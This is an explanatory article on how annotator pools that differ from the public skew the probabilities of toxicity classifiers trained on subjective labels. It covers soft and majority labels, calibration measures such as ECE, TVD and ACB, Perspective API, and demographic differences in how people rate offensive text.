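# How unrepresentative annotators distort the probabilities of classifiers trained on subjective labels

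## What are subjective labels, annotator pools and calibration?

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each category it can assign. Most users read that number as the probability that the text belongs in the category. Websites and researchers use classifiers to find offensive, hateful or toxic comments because there are too many comments for people to check. Developers pay people, known as annotators, to label thousands of examples, then fit the program to those labels, which set its standard of offensiveness. Annotators often differ from the wider public in background and attitudes, and where the two groups would judge a comment differently, the probabilities reflect the annotators' judgments. Most of the direct evidence on the size of that distortion comes from one simulation, by Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning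 NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*.

Take a tweet that called another user "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected five ratings of it from Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks. On a five-step scale two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic and one slightly toxic, and the fifth did not find it toxic at all. When the researchers needed a yes or a no, they counted "moderately toxic" and above as toxic. By that rule three of the five said yes, a share of 0.6. (Had they put the cut one step lower the share would be 0.8, and one step higher, 0.4.)

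None of the five need have made a mistake, because "toxic" is a subjective label, one on which careful people can differ without either being wrong. Such disagreement is common. In the same survey, annotators disagreed on 85% of 107,620 comments, although Kumar and colleagues had deliberately oversampled the kinds of comment that divide people. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, where three crowdworkers marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. Among pairs of annotators who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds for hate speech.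 With only three votes per post, though, we can't rule out that a lone dissenter misread it.

### From votes to a probability

To train a classifier, developers turn each text into numbers, and the program combines those numbers, using a large set of adjustable weights, into a raw score that a final step squeezes into a probability *p*. Training compares *p* with the label *y* and shifts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy:

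−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The program's predictions depend on the value developers use for *y*. With a majority label, also called a hard label, *y* is 1 because three of the five annotators voted "toxic", and the penalty shrinks as *p* approaches 1. With a soft label, *y* is the share of "toxic" votes, 0.6, and the penalty is smallest when *p* is also 0.6. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the majority label as the default for hate speech classifiers. In their soft version, a post with two votes for hate speech and one for offensive is labelled 0.67 hate speech and 0.33 offensive. Developers can also enter every vote as a separate training example, as Eckman and colleagues do, with the same tweet appearing up to twelve times. With five votes, the separate penalties add up to five times the soft-label penalty, so the total is still smallest when *p* is 0.6.

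A classifier gives similar outputs to comments with similar wording, so its output ends up close to the average label across many similar comments. Suppose there are a thousand comments like the one about memes, 60% of annotators would call each one toxic, and five annotators vote on each. The soft labels average 0.6, and a classifier that fits them well outputs about 0.6. The majority labels average 0.68, because that is the chance that at least three of five voters say "toxic". With 25 voters per comment, the average would be about 0.85. So a classifier trained on majority labels estimates how likely a panel is to vote "toxic", while one trained on soft labels estimates what share of annotators would say so. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so a user who sees only the output can't tell which one it is.

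### The pool and the target population

The annotator pool is everyone whose labels make up a training set. The target population is everyone whose judgments the classifier should reflect, such as the adults of a country or the members of one forum. The data don't determine the target population, so someone has to choose it.

A comment's pool label rate is the share of annotators who would call it toxic if one kept drawing them in the pool's own proportions. Its population label rate is the share of the target population who would call it toxic. Five votes give only a rough estimate of the pool label rate. If the true rate is 0.6, the share of five annotators who call the comment toxic has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a result of 0.4 or 0.8 would be unsurprising. In a pilot with ten raters per comment, Kumar and colleagues found that 37% of comments had settled to within 10% of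 their ten-rater average after two ratings, and 78% had after five. More votes from the same pool reduce this scatter but not the difference between the pool and the population.

A hypothetical example shows how large that distance can get. Suppose people who spend hours a day on forums have grown used to insults, so only half of them would call the meme comment toxic, compared with 90% of everyone else. Suppose also that these heavy users make up three quarters of the annotator pool but only a tenth of the public.

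- Pool label rate: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60
- Population label rate: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.86

A classifier that outputs 0.6 for this comment is exactly right for the pool, but 26 percentage points too low for the public and slightly too high for the heavy users alone. These mismatches occur even though the program has no errors and no annotator did the job badly.

Real comments can split groups at least this sharply. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in eight world regions, includes a comment asking whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The aggregated label was "offensive" for annotators from North America, Latin America, the Arab world and the Indian cultural sphere, but "not offensive" for those from Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural sphere. A developer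 who recruited only in Western Europe could therefore have got the opposite label from one who recruited only in North America. This comment was among the most divisive in the collection, and a region might contribute only three ratings to an item, so the example doesn't show how common such splits are.

### Calibration and accuracy

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies they describe. If it gives 100 comments a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be toxic. If only 60 are, scores in that range are too high. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes the version most common in language research, which looks only at the category the classifier ranks first. When the classifier gives that category a probability of 0.9, the category should be correct nine times in ten. "Correct" normally means that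 it matches the majority label, and the paper shows that this standard is faulty when people disagree.

Accuracy is something else, the share of yes-or-no decisions that match the label, with the line usually drawn at 0.5. Imagine 200 comments in two batches of 100, with 80 toxic comments in the first batch and 20 in the second. Three classifiers each give one score to the whole of a batch:

| | Score, first batch (80 toxic) | Score, second batch (20 toxic) | Accuracy | Toxic comments implied by adding up the scores |
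|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 100 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 80% | 130 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100 |

Classifiers 1 and 2 make the same decisions on all 200 comments and get 160 right, so their accuracy is the same. Of the two, only Classifier 1 is calibrated. Classifier 2's probabilities add up to 130 toxic comments, when there were 100. Classifier 3 is also perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell one batch from the other, so good calibration alone is not a reason to use a classifier.

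A comment is toxic in that table only because some group of people labelled it so. A classifier can be calibrated to its annotator pool and badly miscalibrated for the public. Accuracy may not reveal this, as the meme comment shows. Its label rate is 0.60 in the invented pool and 0.86 in the invented public. Both rates are above one half, so "toxic" is the majority label in both groups, and an output of 0.6 counts as a correct prediction for either.

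### Where the probabilities matter

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and offered for free. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, and describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw is shutting down the service, which will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

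Some sites use the scores to remove comments automatically. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects comments that score above a threshold, which its documentation sets at 0.8 by default. In the invented case, that setting keeps the meme comment if it scores 0.60 and removes it if it scores 0.86, so the make-up of the pool decides whether anyone sees it. Discourse, a maker of forum software, describes an add-on that flags posts above a chosen score, or asks the writer to reconsider before posting. A threshold also depends on the scores keeping their meaning over time, and Jigsaw retrained its model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

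Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists gentler uses, including helping moderators review comments. Poor calibration doesn't harm a queue that puts the worst comments first, as long as the scores still rank the comments correctly. The values themselves matter when a site sends comments scoring between, say, 0.4 and 0.8 to a human and lets software handle the rest. They also matter for estimating how common abuse is, because the simplest estimate is the average score, and averaging more comments doesn't remove an error that runs in one direction.

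### Perspective scores as estimates of toxicity

Researchers have often read a Perspective score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) says a score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) treats the score as roughly the chance that a randomly chosen user would call the content toxic. This reading has some basis in how Jigsaw built the training set. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that between three and ten crowdsourced raters labelled each comment, and gives the example of a comment receiving a 0.6 because six of ten raters called it toxic.

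Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, tested Perspective's toxicity scores on comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They drew about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, had five qualified American MTurk workers label each one using Perspective's own definition of toxicity, and treated the majority vote as the true label. They then fitted a calibration curve for each platform, which converts a raw score into the observed frequency of toxic comments at that score. All the curves ran below the line of perfect calibration, so fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 had a toxic majority label. When Wu and Resnick estimated the toxic share for each week of 2022 by averaging the raw scores, the estimates were "consistently too high for all three platforms, by very large margins". After calibration, they put the share at 7.75% on Reddit, 9.39%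 on Twitter/X and 12.93% on YouTube. These estimates are imprecise because they varied considerably with the assumption used to apply the 2021 labels to 2022.

The study dates from 2024 but used comments that were already two or three years old, and Jigsaw had changed the model partway through, in May 2022. However, the error is in the same direction in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, where only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse.

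Attributing this overstatement to unrepresentative annotators would be a mistake, because it has other possible causes. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If 0.8 were the correct probability for a comment in that dataset, the correct probability for a comment with the same score would be about 0.31 in a stream where one comment in ten is toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless comments each have the same distribution of scores in both places. Wu and Resnick mention that Perspective's training comments came from places like Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, where people write differently than they do on social media, as another possible cause.

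Using majority votes as the ground truth probably contributes to the gap as well. If one reader in five finds each of 100 comments toxic, scores that match the share of readers perfectly would add up to 20, but a panel of five readers would produce a toxic majority on only about six of the comments. Measured against those majority votes, the perfect scores would look more than three times too high. A skewed annotator pool may also have widened or narrowed the gap, but Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, and the five MTurk workers whose votes served as the ground truth for each comment were not a random sample of the public either.

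## How can calibration be measured when people disagree?

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. Its confidence in an item is the probability of the category it ranks first, so with a yes/no label a toxicity score of 0.1 counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "not toxic". A tester sorts the items into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

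ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of items in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of items. Suppose a classifier labels ten comments, which fall into two bins by confidence. In the first bin, its confidences are 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, and it gets four of the five comments right. The average confidence is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the gap is 0.10. In the second bin, its confidences are between 0.55 and 0.65, with an average of 0.60. It again gets four of five right, so the gap is 0.20. Each bin holds half the comments, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the gaps don't cancel because the formula uses their absolute values.

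Here too, "right" normally means agreement with the majority label.

### A perfect model with a bad score

Baan and colleagues showed why that goes wrong, using an imaginary "oracle" that outputs the exact shares in which people voted. If 60% of annotators call the meme comment toxic, the oracle outputs 0.6. Its top category is always the one with the most votes, so its accuracy is 100% in every bin. But its confidence is below 1 whenever anyone dissents, and for this comment the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4. The oracle's ECE is therefore the average share of votes that went to losing labels. It would be zero only if the oracle gave every majority label a probability of 1, as if nobody ever disagreed.

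They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset of several thousand sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The dataset's makers chose pairs on which a panel of five had already disagreed. In one pair, the first sentence says that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom" and the second says that she is sewing. 35 people answered "definitely correct", 34 "definitely incorrect" and 31 "neither".

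Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model often used as the base for text classifiers, and compared it with the oracle on about 1,500 of these pairs. They also tried temperature scaling, which corrects a trained model by dividing all its raw scores by one number. Dividing by a number above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the model's decisions stay the same. The last column below gives the average amount of probability that would have to move between labels for the model to match the human votes.

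| | Accuracy | ECE | Mean distance to human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removes nearly four fifths of RoBERTa's ECE but only about a sixth of its distance from the human votes. This was also a favourable test for temperature scaling, because the researchers chose the temperature (2.0) on the test items themselves to minimise ECE. The scaled model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched fewer items almost exactly. On average, the model was more certain than the human voters before scaling and less certain afterwards.

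Labels for abuse can be even more divided than those in ChaosNLI, which is an extreme case by design. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most of a five-person panel considered cyberbullying. All five chose the same severity level for only 4.1% of the comments. Based on the paper's reported vote patterns, the most common level drew about 62% of the votes on average, so a model that reproduced the votes perfectly would have an ECE of roughly 0.38.

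A developer who relies on ECE can also pick the wrong model. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on the full vote shares. Their accuracy was similar (0.769 and 0.778), and the majority-label model had a much lower ECE (0.036 against 0.098). But the vote-share model was closer to the human votes by KL divergence (0.136 against 0.226), which rises steeply when a model gives very little probability to a label that many people chose. This comparison favours the vote-share model because training on vote shares minimises KL divergence, but that model also had lower squared error, which neither model was trained on.

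### Keeping the bins and changing the label

A tester can keep the bins by replacing the majority label with individual annotators' votes. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw one annotator's vote at random for each item, compute ECE against those votes, and average the result over 100 rounds. The oracle does well on this version because, where it outputs 0.6, a randomly drawn vote agrees with it 60% of the time.

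The two versions of ECE can move in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three clusters of items, two of them unanimous and one in which 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another. They fitted temperature scaling to the majority labels. ECE against the majority fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against random votes rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. In the divided cluster every item has the same majority label, so pushing confidence towards 1 always improves the fit to the majority labels, although three people in ten disagree with them. (Corrections fitted to the vote shares avoid this trap.)

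Averaging predictions within bins can hide errors, even when the labels are random votes. Suppose a classifier gives two comments a score of 0.5, but their population label rates are 0.4 and 0.6. Each prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points, but calibration looks perfect because the average label rate in the bin is also 0.5.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the loss from this kind of cancellation the grouping loss. For example, among people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer, everyone in one half could have cancer and only 20% of the other half, which averages to 60%. The paper also reports signs of grouping loss in real vision and language models, especially on data unlike the training data. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that adjusting the scores after training can't remove this loss, because two comments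 with the same score will still share a score after the adjustment.

A skewed annotator pool could easily produce errors that cancel. If the annotators were more tolerant of sexist jokes than the public but less tolerant of swearing, scores would be too low for the jokes and too high for the swearing, and a bin containing both might appear well calibrated.

### Measuring each item separately

To catch such errors, a tester has to compare the prediction with the votes one item at a time. Baan and colleagues propose the total variation distance. If *q* is the model's probability for a label and *p* is the share of people who chose it, the distance for one item is

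TVD = ½ Σ |*q* − *p*|

with the sum running over the labels. Suppose a model gives three labels 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while people split 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and half their sum is 0.2. The half is there because any probability missing from one label turns up on another, and the sum counts it twice.

Eckman and colleagues use absolute calibration bias (ACB), which is the average over *n* items of the gap between the predicted probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes:

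ACB = (1/*n*) Σ |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

For a yes/no label, ACB equals the mean total variation distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the model's errors on "yes" and "no". Both errors are |*q* − *p*|, because the model's two probabilities add up to 1 and so do the public's two rates, so half their sum is also |*q* − *p*|. For the meme comment, where the classifier outputs 0.60 and the public's rate is 0.86, both measures give 0.26. Despite the word "bias" in its name, ACB doesn't show the direction of the error, so a model that is 10 points too high on everything gets the same result as one that is 10 points too low.

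The entropy gap is the entropy of the model's output minus the entropy of the human votes. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures uncertainty and is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split between yes and no. The gap is therefore positive if the model is less certain than people are, and negative if it is more certain. It is useful for finding the comments that divide people, but much less useful for detecting a skewed annotator pool, because it ignores which side has the majority. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model outputs 0.4, the entropy gap is zero, although the total variation distance is 0.2.

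### Noise from small panels

All three measures rely on shares estimated from a few votes. If the true rate is *p* and *k* randomly chosen people vote, the standard error of the observed share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). Even a model that outputs the true rate will differ from the observed share by about that much. The table shows how large the effect is.

| Labels per item | Standard error, true rate 0.6 | ACB of a perfect model, true rate 0.6 | ACB of a perfect model, true rate 0.1 |
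|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

An ACB of 0.11 measured with 12 labels per comment could therefore come from a flawless model. The floor is also lower for rare labels, so a smaller ACB for hate speech than for offensive language doesn't by itself mean the hate speech model is better. Eckman and colleagues compare each prediction with the share of 12 annotators who applied the label, so their ACB values contain some of this noise.

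Comparing two models on the same test labels is safer, but noise hides small differences there too. With a true rate of 0.6 and 12 labels, a model that always outputs 0.55 has an expected ACB of 0.12, hardly distinguishable from the perfect model's 0.11. If the errors all run in one direction, averaging the signed gaps over many comments is a better check, because the random scatter cancels while the shared error remains. As with bins, however, real errors in opposite directions also cancel.

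Baan and colleagues measured the floor. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated each label's share of those votes as the output of a "human" classifier, and scored it against the shares from all 100. Two such classifiers had almost the same spread of errors. RoBERTa's errors had a much wider spread, with or without temperature scaling, so small panels can't explain how far its predictions were from the human votes.

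The number of labels needed depends on the measure. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two models, one that answers in the same proportions as people and one that does so with some added noise, and looked for the smallest number of test labels that would reliably tell them apart. In a simulation based on the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, accuracy needed 2,500 labels and worked best with one per comment. Total variation distance needed only 1,000, but with 120 per comment, so the labels covered only about eight comments. That can be enough in a simulator that draws every comment from one simple distribution, but eight comments are a poor sample of a real forum. The simulation based on D3CODE's offensiveness ratings gave a similar contrast, with two labels per comment for accuracy and 140 for total variation. *Building better AI benchmarks*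 (Korn and Welty, 2026) gives a looser rule, that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that it often takes more than ten to capture the range of opinion reliably.

Those simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. But a strict rater is likely to be strict about everything, so the errors in their labels don't average out across comments. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using DICES, a dataset in which the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With this change, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 for a measure much like total variation distance. In Kumar and colleagues' data, where each group of raters saw a batch of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to compare models by accuracy rose from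 500 to 2,500.

Kohli's experiment varied the number of votes per training item but always tested against all 100. Training on ten votes per item gave 91% of the improvement in KL divergence that training on 100 gave, but only 74% of the improvement in identifying which items divide people. The second figure rose to 89% with 20 votes and 98% with 50. This is likely because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes can estimate fairly well, while entropy, a measure of how divided the votes are, also depends on the small shares. In the same data, the entropy of ten votes correlated at only 0.74 with the entropy of all 100.

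### Whose votes?

Every measure so far compares predictions with people's votes, but none determines whose votes to use. Developers commonly collect one set of labels, train on most of it and test on the rest. If those labels come from a skewed pool, the test labels share the training labels' skew, and the test can't detect the distortion. For the meme comment, the measured error would be zero apart from noise, instead of 0.26, however many votes the tester collected from the pool.

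A similar problem arises in medicine and other fields where a true answer exists but annotators make mistakes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyses this problem and concludes that using a larger test set, averaging labels or taking a majority vote will not in general remove the bias that faulty labels introduce into ECE. The same arithmetic applies to subjective labels if the population label rate replaces the true answer and the difference between the pool's standards and the population's replaces the mistakes.

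Testing on held-out annotators doesn't solve this either. In one version of the experiment, Kohli trained models on the votes of 80 annotators per item and tested them on the votes of the other 20. The model trained on vote shares still did better, so it had not merely learned the quirks of particular annotators. But all 100 annotators were recruited the same way, and Kohli notes that a different pool might give different results. Baan and colleagues similarly concede of their own measure that one population's vote shares are not correct for everyone, and that a single set of votes may mix subgroups whose average describes none of them.

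Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, shows that a summary score can easily hide how much labels depend on the reference group. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts each compared pairs of chatbot answers. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd and expert labels still differed on 23.6% of these, and on 9.2% the two groups preferred opposite answers. Yet ranking the six chatbots by either group's labels gave the same order. Some of the differences in labels must be due to chance, since two pairs of crowdworkers would sometimes disagree as well, and the study measures preferences rather than calibration. Still, a developer looking only at the ranking would have concluded that the choice of annotators made no difference. Jha recommends that anyone reporting agreement with "humans" specify which group of people they mean.

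For a classifier of offensive comments, the reference group should be the target population. A fairly small test set is enough to reveal a general skew. If 1,000 people drawn at random from the target population each labelled one comment, with five people for each of 200 comments, the standard error of the average signed gap would be at most 1.6 percentage points, so a classifier that was 5 points too low overall would be easy to detect. If 50 people labelled 20 comments each instead, the 1,000 labels would give a less certain estimate, because each person's strictness would affect 20 labels.

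## Who labels the data, and do their labels differ from the public's?

An annotator pool misrepresents the public's judgments only if two conditions hold. Its members must differ from the target population in some trait, such as age or political leaning, and people with that trait must label comments differently from people without it. For a trait that splits everyone into groups A and B, the error in a comment's label rate is a product:

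pool label rate − population label rate = (A's share of the pool − A's share of the population) × (A's label rate − B's label rate)

In the meme comment example, with its hypothetical heavy forum users, the error is (0.75 − 0.10) × (0.50 − 0.90) = −0.26, the same 26 points as before. The error is zero if either bracket is zero. For example, a pool of left-handed annotators would cause no error unless left-handed people take offence more or less easily than others.

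This error, called composition bias, comes from groups having the wrong shares in the pool. The formula assumes that each group's members in the pool judge comments like the rest of that group, which may not be true. For example, retired people who sign up for online work are probably more used to the internet than other retired people. This difference is known as within-group selection, and correcting the share of retired people would not remove it.

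### Who the annotators are

Many labels come from crowdworkers on sites such as MTurk and Prolific. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, write that crowdworkers are younger and more educated than the public and have lower incomes. They add that people in poorer countries often label data for clients in richer ones.

The 17,280 American MTurk workers who rated comments for Kumar and colleagues differed from other Americans in several ways. In the table, the public's figures come from the 2020 census for age, Gallup's 2021 polls for politics and LGBTQ+ identity, and a 2021 Pew Research Center survey for religion.

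| | MTurk raters | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 3% | 22% |
| Liberal | 40% | 25% |
| Conservative | 27% | 36% |
| LGBTQ+ | 16% | 7% |
| Religion "very important" | 31% | 41% |

The political rows are only roughly comparable, because the middle option was "independent" in one survey and "moderate" in the other. Still, it seems hard to recruit a politically balanced pool on MTurk, even when researchers try. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) screened workers for racial and political diversity, but their pool was 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

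Academic datasets can depend on a much narrower group. *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments in six languages, had 17 annotators, all university staff or students, including ten undergraduates in artificial intelligence or computer science. Some researchers have also picked crowdworkers for their liberal views, according to Sap and colleagues. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which described their annotators in any detail.

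People also choose whether to do this work. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, and accepted only workers whose earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their work. The task description warned that the comments might be hurtful, and workers could leave before seeing any. People who find abuse upsetting had a good reason to choose another task, so the remaining raters may have been more tolerant of it than others of the same age and background, though nobody measured this.

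There is some evidence that crowdworkers differ from other people in the same demographic groups. Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025), in *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents*, compared time diaries from 136 MTurk workers and 156 Prolific participants with 468 diaries from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey with a random sample. The online workers did less housework and care work and spent more time at home and alone, and these differences remained after the researchers accounted for demographics. The study did not test whether crowdworkers judge comments differently.

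Even when the annotator pool mirrors the public, the few people who label a given comment may not. If 13% of annotators are Black and five people label each comment, about half of the comments will have no Black annotator. The label on any one comment therefore depends on who happened to see it, though a classifier that learns from many similar comments can average over this variation.

### Traits that go with different labels

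Sap and colleagues measured how annotators' identities and beliefs relate to their ratings. In their first study, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were ordinary posts in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearwords but didn't insult any group. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. The table shows how these answers correlated with ratings of offensiveness.

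| | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearwords | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | not significant | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 | not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | +0.25 | not significant |

Measured by squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation between people in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts, political leaning for about a seventh, and race for only about 1%. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White participants 3.59. The link with racist beliefs partly reflects overlapping wording. One of the posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the questions used to measure those beliefs.

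Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing more offensive. An annotator pool with too many liberals would therefore tend to label anti-Black posts offensive too often and swearing too rarely.

The findings on AAE are weaker. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), and nothing predicted whether people found them offensive. The second study used 571 posts and 173 annotators, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but these posts could also contain swearwords or slurs. Black and White annotators did not differ clearly in their ratings of AAE in either study.

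Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective API's scores resembled. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who ranked high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who ranked low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

Kumar and colleagues studied a broader range of comments, from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They estimated how much each trait changed the odds that someone would call a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. If 30% of people call a comment toxic, the odds are 3 to 7. The last column applies each result to a comment that 30% of the comparison group call toxic.

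| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
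| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

People who have been targets of abuse tend to rate comments more harshly, while those who have only witnessed it tend to rate them less harshly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets feel for other victims and that witnesses have become desensitised. But they asked about these experiences after the rating task, so reading the comments may have influenced the answers.

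Annotators' politics made almost no difference here, though it clearly mattered in the study by Sap and colleagues. This could be because the comments were a random mix. If conservatives are harsher on some comments and more lenient on others, the differences can cancel out in the average.

The results for age don't agree either. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people under 35 called comments toxic more often than those aged 35 to 44. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) found the reverse in Wikipedia comments, which annotators over 30 labeled toxic 15.1% of the time and younger ones 12.5%. The largest gap in the Wikipedia data was between native English speakers (16.9%) and non-native speakers (11.8%). Women in that data also used the label more often than men (16.4% against 12.1%), while Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference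 between men and women.

To avoid a skewed pool, Pei and Jurgens built their POPQUORN dataset with a Prolific sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher on average, White annotators 0.10 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or by education, though more educated people gave lower ratings in a separate task on the politeness of emails.

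The comments' existing offensiveness scores, from an earlier dataset called Ruddit, correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White annotators but at only about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens therefore suspect that most of Ruddit's annotators were White. But noise alone could explain the whole gap. In a representative sample with about nine ratings per comment, roughly six come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. One rating is much noisier than an average of six, especially when agreement between annotators is low, and here it was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, a score that correlates at 0.66 with an average of six ratings should correlate at about 0.42 with a single rating, even if Black and White annotators have identical standards.

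### How little demographics explain

The demographic differences in POPQUORN are in doubt. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated the analysis but added a personal baseline for each annotator, because some people are stricter than others. With that one change, every significant demographic effect disappeared.

The original model treated 13,036 ratings as independent evidence about groups, although they came from only 262 people who rated about 50 comments each. A few lenient Hispanic annotators could have produced hundreds of low ratings. If people's personal baselines have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two groups of 131 people has a standard error of about 0.07, whereas the original model reported 0.02 for the gap between women and men. The new analysis doesn't prove that the groups share the same standards, because 262 people are too few to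 detect small differences. Kumar and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because their 17,280 raters judged only 20 comments each.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help predict how a particular person will rate a text. They combined five datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on the texts alone, on the texts plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or on the texts plus the annotator's ID number.

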